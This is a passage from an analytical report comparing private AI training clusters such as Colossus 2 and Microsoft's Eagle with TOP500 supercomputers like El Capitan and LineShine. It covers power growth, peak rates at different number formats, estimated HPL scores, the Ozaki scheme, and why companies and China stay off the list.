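| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,246 | IT capacity | 1,246 |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 946 | IT capacity | 946 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 280–300 | Facility capacity | 255–285 |
| LineShine | 42.2 | Average during HPL | 63 |
| Aurora | 38.7 | Average during HPL | 58 |
| Fugaku | 29.9 | Average during HPL | 45 |
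| El Capitan | 29.7 | Average during HPL | 45 |
| Frontier | 24.6 | Average during HPL | 37 |

The two power figures for the first Colossus are versions of the same calculation, not separate measurements. Pilz and colleagues multiplied 200,000 GPUs by 700 watts each, by 2.03 for other computing equipment and by 1.10 for the building, which gives 313 megawatts, and rounded the result to 300. With the factor of 1.82 that Epoch AI now uses for other equipment, the calculation gives 280 megawatts, the figure Epoch AI later published.

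Dividing 946 by LineShine's listed 42.2 gives a ratio of about 22, but this compares a peak with an average. The ratio is about 15 when both figures are for peak IT power.

The comparison can also be corrected by adjusting Colossus 2's figure. At 60–80% of capacity, which Epoch AI takes as average use, Colossus 2 would have drawn about 570 to 760 megawatts, or 13 to 18 times LineShine's benchmark power. That range includes the earlier ratio of 15, even though a benchmark works a machine harder than ordinary use does. If Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 were too high by a factor of 1.4, the site would still have had more than ten times LineShine's power. For scale, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

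Companies took the lead in power slightly later than in 16-bit computing rate. Pilz and colleagues put both Frontier and the Meta cluster that overtook it in early 2024 at about 40 megawatts of facility power. Meta's newer GPUs did more work with the same electricity. A government machine was still the largest by power, because Aurora was already running and the same method gives it about 66 megawatts. The first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus needed about 140 megawatts, so companies took the lead in power by September 2024, or somewhat earlier if the dataset missed another company's large site.

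### How fast power has grown

Summit had the highest power requirement of the leading AI clusters in January 2019, at 13 megawatts. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine from 2013, needed 24 megawatts, but it was no longer among the ten fastest. Clusters first passed 100 megawatts in 2024. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading clusters' power requirements and found that they doubled about every 13 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold growth a year.

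The power record itself grew more slowly. It rose 23-fold in a little over six years, from Summit's 13 megawatts to Colossus's 300, or one doubling every 16 months. As with computing rate, starting from Summit lowers the calculated growth rate.

Growth has sped up since mid-2024. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity doubled every seven months over about the same period, so computing capacity per watt must have risen about 1.4-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar rate of 1.34-fold for 2019 to 2025 and attributed nearly all of it to more efficient chips. They estimated that AI data centres already lost only about a tenth of their power to cooling and conversion, so improvements to the buildings could contribute little.

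Pilz and colleagues also made a forecast that can now be compared with what happened. They started from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 and assumed that power would keep doubling every year. A year and a half of this growth gives:

300 × 2^1.5 ≈ 850 megawatts by September 2026.

Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power by then. The forecast was for facility power, which includes cooling. On that basis the site drew between 1.04 gigawatts, using Pilz and colleagues' overhead, and 1.32 gigawatts, using Epoch AI's, which is 20–55% above the trend. In their table, Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster will reach one gigawatt in June 2027, about a year after Colossus 2 did. Some of the excess may come from Epoch AI's looser definition of a site.

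### Nine gigawatts by 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended the same trend and forecast that the leading cluster would need 2 gigawatts in June 2028 and 9 in June 2030. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and more than any existing industrial site used. They expected trouble with permits, equipment supplies and perhaps local opposition. They thought power would limit growth before chips or money did.

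Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a later, lower forecast. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, and Epoch AI expect a leading training run to need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. This forecast is for a single run, which may use only part of a site, or parts of several, so both forecasts could be right.

Colossus 2 was at roughly 1.7 gigawatts, including cooling, in late November 2026. After the fast growth of 2025 and 2026, power would need to double about every 18 months, rather than every year, to reach the forecast 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

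The plans Epoch AI knows of would bring slightly slower growth than that. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 megawatts that year. Going from 1,246 to 2,263 megawatts in about a year and a half is a rate of doubling every 21 months.

These plans are weak evidence about 2030, though. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and companies have built some of the largest sites in under two years, so construction of the largest site of 2030 may not have started yet. Plans can also be delayed, as when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

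### Whether the chips are running, and who uses them

A finished building with cooling could hold all of its chips, some of them or none. The best sign of activity in an ordinary satellite image is fan motion. Satellite cameras record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured smears. Epoch AI used these smears to judge that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating. Drones with thermal cameras can show heat directly. Both methods show that the cooling is working, which suggests that some chips are running, but neither can show whether the building is full or half full.

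Satellite images show much less about some sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) explains that this site, like many of Amazon's, has no external cooling infrastructure. Its figure of 1,037 megawatts is based on regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and third-party reporting, so it lacks the independent check that was possible at Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects designs without external cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. A company could also own a good deal of computing in data centres of less than 100 megawatts without any of them appearing in the ranking.

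A building's fans and generators also don't show what its chips are doing. The same GPUs can train a new model one week and answer users' requests the next. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming-software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. If they divide the site, none of them has a 946-megawatt training cluster, even though the building looks the same from above.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the first Colossus had grown to 340 megawatts of IT power by June 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of its computing capacity. Analysts learned of the new tenant from the agreement, because a change of tenant doesn't require new chillers that would show up in satellite images.

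## How large the gap is at each number format: a calculation from chip specifications

Colossus 2's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic is about 33 times El Capitan's. In the 64-bit arithmetic that HPL requires, it could be about two to ten times El Capitan's, depending on which of two Nvidia chips makes up most of the cluster.

### Peak rates in three formats

The table gives peak rates in exaflop/s, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's dense rate. The last column gives HPL scores.

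| Machine | FP64 peak | FP16 peak | FP8 peak | HPL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 2.82 | 44 | 88 | 1.81, measured |
| LineShine | 2.74 | 11 | No FP8 (40 in 8-bit integers) | 2.20, measured |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 13.4 | 198 | 396 | 7.8, estimated |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 4.4–23 | 1,460 | 2,920 | 3.6–19, estimated |

El Capitan's core count implies 45,000 of AMD's MI300A chips, which are almost exactly as fast as H100s at 16 and 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues think xAI probably installed 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in Colossus. The two chips have the same arithmetic rates. Joubert, writing on John D. Cook's blog, used a more cautious 60 teraflop/s per chip for 64-bit work, because the real rate depends on how the owner caps power and clock speed. That would lower Colossus's FP64 peak to 12 exaflop/s.

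*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives LineShine's rates for short number formats. LineShine's processors handle 8-bit integers but not FP8, so an FP8 training job would presumably have to run at the 16-bit rate. At 16 bits, LineShine, the world's No. 1, is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. Microsoft's Eagle has 14,400, so it is about 30% faster in the format that developers used for most training until recently. Eagle's HPL score is only a quarter of LineShine's.

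Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Each of the site's newer GPUs counts as about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, which implies roughly 583,000 GPUs. Cleanview gives a similar number, 550,000.

Colossus is 4.8 times as fast as El Capitan at FP64 and 4.5 times as fast at both shorter formats. The format makes little difference here because the H100 and the MI300A have similar ratios of speed between formats. Colossus's lead over LineShine grows from 4.9-fold at FP64 to 18-fold at FP16. Eagle's lead over Fugaku also grows, from 1.3-fold on HPL to 6.7-fold at 8 bits.

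The FP64 column somewhat exaggerates Colossus's lead over El Capitan. El Capitan's listed peak works out to 63 teraflop/s per chip, but AMD advertises about 123 for 64-bit matrix multiplication, which is what the H100's figure of 67 is for. Using AMD's matrix rate would cut the ratio from 4.8 to about 2.4. HPL scores avoid this problem because they record the speed a machine achieved.

### Estimating HPL scores from Eagle

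Eagle achieved about 39 teraflop/s per H100 on HPL. Dividing a government machine's HPL score by that rate gives the number of H100s a company would need to match that score. The last column gives the number needed to match the same machine's 16-bit peak.

| Machine to match | HPL score, exaflop/s | H100s needed on HPL | H100s needed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2023–2024 | About 1.2 | 31,000 | 14,600 |
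| El Capitan | 1.81 | 46,000 | 44,000 |
| LineShine | 2.20 | 56,000 | 11,000 |

Meta's 24,576-chip cluster led Frontier at 16 bits. But using Eagle's rate, Lockwood estimated the cluster's HPL score at 0.96 exaflop/s, about 20% lower than Frontier's.

JUPITER Booster provides a good check on this estimate. It uses Nvidia's GH200, which pairs an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same Hopper generation as the H100. Its core count in Meuer and colleagues' data file implies that it has 23,536 GH200s, only 4% fewer than the number of GPUs in Meta's cluster, and it scored 1.000 exaflop/s. At JUPITER's rate per GPU, Meta's cluster would have reached 1.04 exaflop/s, still below Frontier's score.

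So the crossover date depends on the format:

- **8 bits:** by November 2023. Frontier's chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so about 7,300 H100s would match it, and Eagle had nearly twice that many.
- **16 bits:** by March 2024, when Meta announced its clusters.
- **64 bits, on HPL:** by September 2024, when xAI brought the first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus online. At Eagle's rate they would have scored 3.9 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's first score two months later.

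The HPL date could be too late. A company needed little more than two Eagles on one network to beat Frontier. Lockwood interprets Microsoft's announcements to mean that Microsoft was adding the equivalent of five Eagles a month in early 2024, though spread over many sites. Google's Papillion site, the best candidate for an earlier crossover at low precision, doesn't affect the HPL date, because Google's TPUs have no 64-bit arithmetic units.

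### Whether the rate per chip would hold at 100,000 chips

Eagle is much smaller than Colossus, and a larger machine might achieve lower performance per chip. The June 2026 data file includes several machines of different sizes with Hopper GPUs, so we can compare their rates per GPU. The GPU counts below come from core counts.

| Machine | Hopper GPUs | HPL score, petaflop/s | Teraflop/s per GPU |
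|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 3,328 | 145 | 43.6 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,040 | 217 | 43.0 |
| Maximus-02, Core42 | 5,120 | 156 | 30.5 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,400 | 435 | 41.8 |
| Eagle, Microsoft | 14,400 | 561 | 39.0 |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany | 23,536 | 1,000 | 42.5 |

Machine size makes little difference to performance per GPU in this range. The largest machine did better per GPU than Eagle, and one of the smaller machines did worst, so tuning and networking probably matter more. JUPITER's score may be hard to repeat, though. Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*, infers from the list that the run used all 5,884 of the machine's nodes for just over two hours, and notes that a machine of that size usually has at least one failed node.

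The machines with AMD's MI300A cover a wider range of sizes. Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan at the same laboratory, has 4,608 of these chips and achieved 45.2 teraflop/s from each. HPC7, with 13,736, achieved 41.6, and El Capitan, with 45,000, achieved 40.2. The rate per chip therefore fell by about 11% as the machine grew about tenfold. If Colossus's rate per GPU fell by the same proportion for each tenfold increase beyond Eagle's size, its 200,000 GPUs would score about 6.8 exaflop/s instead of 7.8.

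Fugaku reached 82% of its peak on HPL with about 159,000 processors, so the benchmark can run efficiently on more than 100,000. But each of Fugaku's processors is roughly 20 times slower than an H100 at 64 bits, which gives the network much more time to supply it with data. Nobody has published an HPL result for 100,000 fast GPUs, and network delays or failures during the run could reduce the score further than these trends suggest.

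They would have to reduce it a lot to change the order. Colossus would need only 11 teraflop/s per GPU to match LineShine, 72% less than Eagle achieved. Even at Maximus-02's rate, the lowest in the table, Colossus would score 6.1 exaflop/s.

### Why a newer cluster could score lower

The estimates so far depend on the H100, which has substantial 64-bit hardware. Nvidia has since given more of each chip to short number formats. The table gives dense peak rates per GPU in teraflop/s.

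| Chip | FP64 | FP8 | FP8 rate as a multiple of FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 | About 40 | 5,000 | 125 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 1.4 | 5,000 | 3,600 |

The B300 row comes from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The rack's FP64 rate is 100 teraflop/s, or 1.4 teraflop/s per GPU, about a fiftieth of the H100's. Its FP8 rate is listed as 720 petaflop/s, or 10 petaflop/s per GPU, but such rates assume sparsity, according to a footnote in OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of the specifications. The dense rate is half as high. Lockwood describes the chip as having "essentially no FP64 performance" and considers it designed more for running models than for training them.

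Amazon's Trainium chips, like Google's TPUs, have no 64-bit units, so clusters of either chip would have to run HPL on their servers' CPUs.

Colossus 2 shows how much this matters. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses both B200s and B300s, but doesn't give the proportions. Suppose all 583,000 GPUs were B300s. Their combined 64-bit peak would be:

583,000 × 1.39 teraflop/s ≈ 0.81 exaflop/s.

That is less than half of El Capitan's HPL score, although the site's 8-bit rate is 33 times El Capitan's. Matching El Capitan's score with Blackwell Ultra GPUs alone would take about 1.3 million of them, even if the benchmark ran at 100% of peak.

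Using the ordinary processors as well would raise the score. A GB300 rack has 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors, with 2,592 cores in all. Each core can complete sixteen 64-bit operations per clock cycle, so at 3.1 gigahertz, the speed listed for Grace in Alps, the 36 processors would reach about 129 teraflop/s, more than the rack's 72 GPUs. With both, the hypothetical Colossus 2 would have a peak of 1.85 exaflop/s, and at Eagle's 66% efficiency it would score about 1.2 exaflop/s. It would rank fourth, behind LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier.

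The real Colossus 2 would do better than this, because the first phase's GPUs, about 110,000 of them, are B200s. At the 33 teraflop/s per B200 that SoftBank's CHIE-4 achieved on HPL, they would score 3.6 exaflop/s, the bottom of the range in the first table. The top of the range, 19 exaflop/s, assumes that the whole site has B200s. SpaceXAI would probably leave any B300s out of an HPL run, because they would slow down the faster chips.

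A lower HPL score doesn't necessarily make a chip worse for science, because many scientific programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Lockwood argues that the B200 is a better scientific chip than the H100, since it has similar 64-bit speed and faster memory. At the November 2025 presentation of the list, Strohmaier showed that Blackwell machines ranked higher on HPCG, a benchmark limited mainly by memory speed, than on HPL. This argument holds for the B200 but is much weaker for the B300, which has so little 64-bit capacity that arithmetic could become the bottleneck even in programs that move a lot of data to and from memory.

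### How the Ozaki scheme rebuilds 64-bit results

Software can recover 64-bit accuracy from low-precision hardware. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, speeds up matrix multiplication. Nearly all the arithmetic in HPL is matrix multiplication, because practical versions of the program eliminate unknowns in large blocks.

The idea resembles long multiplication. To multiply 4,723 by 6,815 with a calculator that accepts only two-digit numbers, split them into 47 and 23, and 68 and 15. Four small products, shifted to the right places and added, give the exact answer:

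47 × 68 × 10,000 + (47 × 15 + 23 × 68) × 100 + 23 × 15 = 32,187,245.

Leaving out the last product, 23 × 15, would change the answer by only about 0.001%.

The Ozaki scheme does this in binary for whole matrices. To multiply matrices A and B on hardware for 8-bit integers:

1. The program scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, so that the numbers in it share one scale.
2. It cuts every number into pieces of 7 bits, leaving one bit for the sign. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so eight pieces are enough if the numbers in a row are of similar size. This turns A into eight matrices of small integers, A₁ to A₈, and B into B₁ to B₈.
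3. It multiplies pairs of these matrices on the 8-bit units. The product of two 7-bit integers has at most 14 bits, and the hardware adds the products up in 32-bit integers. More than 100,000 products fit without overflow, so the sums are exact.
4. It shifts each result to its proper place and adds them all in 64-bit arithmetic:

AB ≈ Σ 2^(−7(i + j)) AᵢBⱼ, over all pairs with i + j ≤ 9.

The program skips the remaining pairs because they fall below the last digit that a 64-bit number can hold. That leaves 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 multiplications instead of 64. If the numbers in a row differ greatly in size, the small ones lose digits in the first step, and the program needs more pieces. HPL is an easy case because it fills its matrix with random numbers of similar size.

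Doing 36 multiplications can be faster than native arithmetic on a B200, but not on an H100. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, and a thirty-sixth of that is 55 teraflop/s, less than its native rate of 67. A B200 performs about 5,000 trillion, which gives 139 teraflop/s, 3.5 times its native rate. These are upper limits, since splitting and adding also take time. Newer versions of the scheme need fewer multiplications.

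The B300 gains less than one would expect from its FP8 speed, because Nvidia also reduced its 8-bit integer rate. Nvidia's specification sheet lists 24,000 trillion operations per second for the whole rack, or about 333 trillion per GPU. Dividing that by 36 gives at most 9 teraflop/s. Programmers can build similar schemes on FP8 units, but they have to split the numbers into more pieces because an FP8 number holds fewer significant bits.

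Lockwood notes that the scheme can match the accuracy of native 64-bit hardware at much higher speed, though the TOP500 doesn't accept it. Allowing it would mostly help clusters of B200s. With 36 multiplications, 110,000 B200s would have a peak of about 15 exaflop/s instead of 4.4. LineShine would gain nothing, because a thirty-sixth of its 8-bit integer rate is 1.1 exaflop/s, less than half its native peak. Many of Google's TPUs also multiply 8-bit integers quickly, so Google could enter machines that have no 64-bit units.

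### Would LineShine make the top five?

When LineShine took first place in June 2026, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems (The Standard, Hong Kong, 2026).

Goodrich was clearly right about low-precision arithmetic. LineShine's 8-bit integer rate is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's dataset has about 40 sites above that level by late June. Some of these sites may not run as single machines, but the margin is large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

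However, the TOP500 ranks machines by HPL, so the remark is true of the list only if at least five private machines would score above 2.2 exaflop/s. A machine would need about 56,000 H100s or 67,000 B200s to reach that score. The table lists the best candidates, using 39 teraflop/s for each H100 or H200 and 33 for each B200.

| Cluster | Owner | Chips counted | Evidence for the chip type | Estimated HPL score, exaflop/s |
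|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 H100s and H200s | Company reports | 7.8 |
| Cluster used for the 98,304-GPU test | Meta | 98,304 H100s | Meta's research paper | 3.8 |
| Colossus 2, first phase | SpaceXAI | 110,000 B200s | SpaceX's filing | 3.6 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 146,000 B200s | Assumed | 4.8 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 99,000 B200s | Assumed | 3.3 |
| Goodyear, Arizona | Microsoft | 83,000 B200s | Assumed | 2.7 |

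The three assumed figures are Epoch AI's estimates of each site's capacity in late 2025, converted into B200s. If a site had older H100s instead, its score would be higher. If it had B300s, which Nvidia was already shipping by then, its score could be far lower. To beat LineShine, Microsoft would need B200s in a little under half of Atlanta's GPU slots and about 80% of Goodyear's, and Oracle would need them in about two-thirds of Abilene's.

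Three machines are fairly secure in their lead over LineShine, so Goodrich's remark holds if two of the other three also beat it. That seems likely, so the remark is probably right for HPL too, but this is much less certain than the low-precision comparison. The remark also depends on using "hyperscalers" loosely enough to include SpaceXAI. Without SpaceXAI's two machines, all four of the others would have to beat LineShine, along with a fifth, such as Meta's Prometheus or Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Both are large enough if they have enough B200s.

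Amazon's New Carlisle was among the largest AI sites in the world that June, and Google had more than a dozen sites in the dataset, but both companies would contribute little because Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs can't do HPL's arithmetic natively.

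## Why most large AI clusters are not on the TOP500

Most AI companies probably stay off the TOP500 because being on it would bring them little. The evidence is indirect, since no large AI company appears to have explained publicly why it doesn't enter. The available explanations come from the list's authors, industry analysts and people who have worked on the machines, such as Lockwood, who wrote two of the most detailed accounts while working at Microsoft.

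The closest thing to a company statement came from Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, at a Microsoft conference in May 2024. He said the 14,400 GPUs that earned Eagle third place were "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft was evidently content to test part of the machine and let the score stand, but Russinovich didn't say why.

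### What an HPL run costs

Before a full HPL run, engineers test the servers and remove the slow ones, because all the GPUs wait for the slowest at each step. They also choose a problem size and try different ways of dividing the matrix among the GPUs. The run itself then takes up the whole machine. JUPITER Booster's run for the November 2025 list occupied all 5,884 of its nodes for two hours and seven minutes. Eagle's run took only 32.5 minutes, according to Lockwood. The times and speeds imply that JUPITER's problem needed seven times as many operations as Eagle's.

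The main expense is the work the GPUs could have done instead. The costs in the table assume a round figure of $3 per GPU-hour for renting an H100. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, and the costs would change in proportion to the rent.

| Run | GPUs | Time | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, November 2023 | 14,400 | 33 minutes | $23,000 |
| JUPITER Booster, November 2025 | 23,536 | 2 hours 7 minutes | $150,000 |
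| Hypothetical cluster, no failures | 100,000 | 64 minutes | $320,000 |
| Hypothetical cluster, a failure every 50 minutes | 100,000 | 2.6 hours | $790,000 |
| Hypothetical cluster, a failure every 18 minutes | 100,000 | 16 hours | $4.9 million |

The hypothetical cluster has H100s that run as fast as Eagle's, and the two failure rates come from Meta's experience with large training jobs. HPL has to start again after a failure, so the last two rows include all the attempts an owner would need on average. If one run takes t minutes, failures come every m minutes and each restart takes 10 minutes, the expected total is:

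(m + 10) × (e^(t/m) − 1) minutes.

Even $4.9 million is only about 0.14% of the cost of 100,000 GPUs at $35,000 each, the price implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus. Using the full cluster for a week of tuning would cost about $50 million more, but engineers could do most of the tuning on a small part of the machine or before its first users arrive. According to The Next Platform, some owners may run HPL during this early testing and never submit the result.

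An owner can also enter a much smaller machine. Microsoft's only new entry in November 2024 was Reindeer, a cluster of 960 H200s that came 32nd (Lockwood, 2024, *SC'24 recap*). A colleague of Lockwood's ran the benchmark and handled the submission. An hour on 960 GPUs costs less than $3,000 at the rate used in the table.

Microsoft was then installing about 70,000 GPUs a month, enough for more than 70 clusters like Reindeer. Lockwood pointed out that the hyperscalers could fill the list with such standard clusters, which would make every rank below 32nd meaningless. They haven't done so, and the cost of GPU time can't be the reason.

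Staff time may matter more. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls running HPL a distraction in an age of private clusters. Few engineers can get a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs working, and Lockwood (2023), in *SC'23 Recap*, notes that even the US government can claim priority only for chips, not for skilled people. A company racing to train its next model might reasonably refuse to spare these engineers for a few days to run HPL. That could explain why a newly built giant cluster is not on the list, but not why one that has been running for a year is still missing.

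### Secrecy and the risk of a poor score

A TOP500 entry discloses a cluster's chip and network, and anyone can work out the number of GPUs from the core count. Google publishes little about where it puts its chips, so it might well object to sharing these details. Meta and xAI have less reason to object, since Meta announced the exact size of its two H100 clusters in 2024 and xAI publicised the size of Colossus.

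An owner can also take a high rank without revealing its total capacity. Microsoft did this with Eagle, whose full size it has never disclosed. Large companies are cautious even about small disclosures. Lockwood describes a "comical amount of legal and marketing process" for choosing a public name, and says "Reindeer" had the advantage of being unlikely to offend anyone.

Competitors could still learn from an HPL score how well the network and the rest of the machine work together, which they can't learn from a GPU count. As Joubert argues, the benchmark tests communication and stability as well as arithmetic, so a company might worry about a low result.

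Aurora's first entry shows the risk of submitting an incomplete result. In late 2023, Argonne National Laboratory couldn't yet run its new machine reliably at full size. Rather than wait six months and risk being overshadowed by El Capitan, Argonne submitted a run on 5,439 of the 10,624 nodes, which scored 585 petaflop/s and came second. Lockwood recalls gloomy headlines and people wondering whether the full machine would use twice the power and still lose to Frontier. About half the people Lockwood spoke to thought Argonne should have waited.

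Tom's Hardware reported that Argonne was again unable to submit a full-system run of Aurora for the next edition of the TOP500. The partial-system result still passed an exaflop/s, and Argonne publicised Aurora's first place on HPL-MxP. Aurora's listed HPL score has not changed since.

A company can run HPL privately and withhold a result it dislikes, while a national laboratory that has promised the world's fastest machine can hardly avoid publishing its result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether xAI or Meta tried the benchmark and failed, or never tried it. Microsoft's two results show no sign of a problem, with Eagle reaching 66% of its theoretical peak and Reindeer more than 80%. But both systems used InfiniBand networks, so their results don't show how a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on Ethernet would perform.

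### What a rank is worth

National laboratories depend on governments, which care about first place. At a conference in June 2026, James Lin, vice director of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's supercomputing centre, predicted that LineShine's win would alarm the United States and bring its Department of Energy more money for supercomputers. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, thinks this is almost certainly right.

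AI companies raise money without a TOP500 ranking. Their announcements describe clusters by number of chips, gigawatts of power or comparison with El Capitan, and customers can try the models themselves, so an HPL score would add little to a sales pitch.

Most of the companies on the list sell computing or equipment, as we would expect if publicity is the main benefit of being listed. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Nebius, Core42, Yotta, SoftBank, NTT and Telus among the owners of AI-related entries. Most of them rent out computing or sell telecoms services. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, has a listed cluster with about 2,000 H100s and a TOP500 score of 84.3 petaflop/s. SoftBank entered two nearly identical clusters of about that size in 2024. The week before, Nvidia had announced that SoftBank and universities, research institutions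 and businesses across Japan would use SoftBank's machines.

Microsoft presented Eagle in much the same way. At the list's November 2023 presentation, Prabhat Ram of Microsoft stressed that the company had built Eagle from virtual machines it already offered to the public, and that it was not a one-off "stunt machine". Microsoft also showed one of the servers at its stand. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) made a similar point, telling readers that "you can use it", while national laboratories restrict access to approved users. Eagle's third place was good evidence that Azure could run large scientific jobs, and Microsoft didn't need to repeat the demonstration each time it added GPUs.

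This explanation has exceptions. Balci's list also includes DeepL, which sells translation. Microsoft issued no press release about Reindeer, so publicity can't have been its only reason for entering the machine. Amazon and Google rent out computing to many of the same customers as Microsoft, yet neither has a machine near the top of the TOP500. Perhaps they think their cloud businesses are already well known enough.

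The other explanations fit Colossus least well. When El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with 1.74 exaflop/s, the 100,000 H100s in Colossus could probably have scored about 3.9 exaflop/s. xAI had already publicised how many chips it had, the chips were good at 64-bit arithmetic, and a run would have cost very little compared with the machine. Either xAI saw no value in the title or it doubted that the cluster could complete the test. The first seems more likely, because Musk had by then received worldwide attention for building Colossus in 122 days.

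### Whether a more relevant benchmark would help

HPL measures how fast a machine solves equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which critics reasonably argue is a poor guide to its performance in AI training. It is also a poor guide to performance on much scientific work. The 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, went to a system for predicting tsunamis. Its best program ran at 5.2% of the chips' peak rate on El Capitan, according to a passage that Lockwood quotes from the winning paper, while HPL reached 64% on the same machine. An alternative version of the program reached 5.5% but took longer to produce the answer.

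Laboratories submit HPL results even though the benchmark resembles their work poorly, so a poor match alone wouldn't necessarily keep a company from submitting. The company would also have to be indifferent to its rank.

HPL-MxP allows low-precision arithmetic, so it partly tests whether the 64-bit format is the main obstacle. If it were, AI companies should be much more common in the HPL-MxP rankings, but in June 2026 SoftBank's CHIE-4 was the only company AI cluster among the ten fastest results. The test is only partial because HPL-MxP still solves linear equations and few people outside supercomputing have heard of it. Nvidia and Microsoft, whose customers read MLPerf results, have each entered more than 10,000 GPUs in that benchmark, which measures actual training.

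The organisers of HPL-MxP also never specified how to rank results that use different short formats. AIST, a Japanese public research institute, ran the test on ABCI 3.0 in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and the same machine ranked both sixth and tenth. Strohmaier raised the problem at the November 2025 presentation. An AI company could enter its cluster using whichever format gave the fastest result, so a ranking of AI clusters would mean little without a clearer rule.

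Hardware explains some companies' absence better than others'. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no 64-bit units, and Nvidia's B300 has very little 64-bit capacity. But companies were already absent from the list when they were buying H100s, which do well on HPL. Google and Amazon also own many Nvidia GPUs they could have used.

The TOP500's ban on the Ozaki scheme can't explain those earlier absences either, because the basic version wouldn't speed up an H100, though it would help a B200 a good deal. As companies replace their H100s, hardware and rules are therefore becoming stronger reasons to stay off the list, even if they had little to do with decisions in 2023 and 2024.

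### An American university centre that stays away

Some scientific centres don't submit results either. The Next Platform says the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, boycotts the list. NCSA kept its Blue Waters machine off the TOP500 as early as 2012. William Kramer, who helped lead that project, argued that HPL was a poor guide to how much science a machine could do.

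NCSA has no commercial rivals to keep secrets from, and its machines run the kind of work the TOP500 was made for. Its absence from the list supports the complaint that HPL has little relevance to real workloads, in this case scientific ones rather than AI. It also suggests that a centre can attract money and users without a rank. NCSA may have other reasons for staying off the list today, but its case shows that an owner can object to HPL even when its machine would not score badly.

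### Why China stopped and then entered LineShine

China's largest machines disappeared from the list for a different reason. Researchers in China told Dongarra that they had to keep their machines off the list to avoid attention from the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026). The United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, which means American companies need a licence to sell them controlled technology.

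In June 2026, Lin presented a slide that matched Chinese TOP500 entries to institutions under sanctions. In Lockwood's summary, the United States had turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The match doesn't prove that a high rank caused the sanctions, because the centres with the fastest machines were also the ones American officials had most reason to worry about, and the officials could have learned about those machines in other ways. But a Chinese centre that needed American chips had good reason not to risk being listed.

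Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting systems to the TOP500. Lockwood and Balci give 2016, Tom's Hardware says around 2021, and The Standard says 2023. The 2016 date can only apply to China's largest machines. Sunway TaihuLight, which joined the list that year, was the last Chinese system to rank first before LineShine, but ServerNews mentions a November 2018 entry with processors from the Chinese company Hygon. Balci counted 40 Chinese systems still on the list before LineShine joined. China probably withdrew gradually, starting with its most sensitive machines.

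Although Chinese researchers couldn't submit these machines to the TOP500, they could publish results obtained on them. Papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize reported results from OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which many specialists believe passed an exaflop/s years before LineShine.

LineShine's designers had less to lose from sanctions, because they used processors and a network designed in China. Dongarra was told on a visit to China that they felt able to submit the machine to the TOP500 because it was built without government funding, according to a *New York Times* report that Lockwood cites. But Lockwood also heard that they had to fight Chinese officials for permission.

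The claim about funding is a little hard to accept. LineShine is at a national supercomputing centre, and its processors are so specialised that Lockwood doubts anyone will use them in another machine. Nobody at the June conference said who, if not the government, had paid to design and manufacture the processors.

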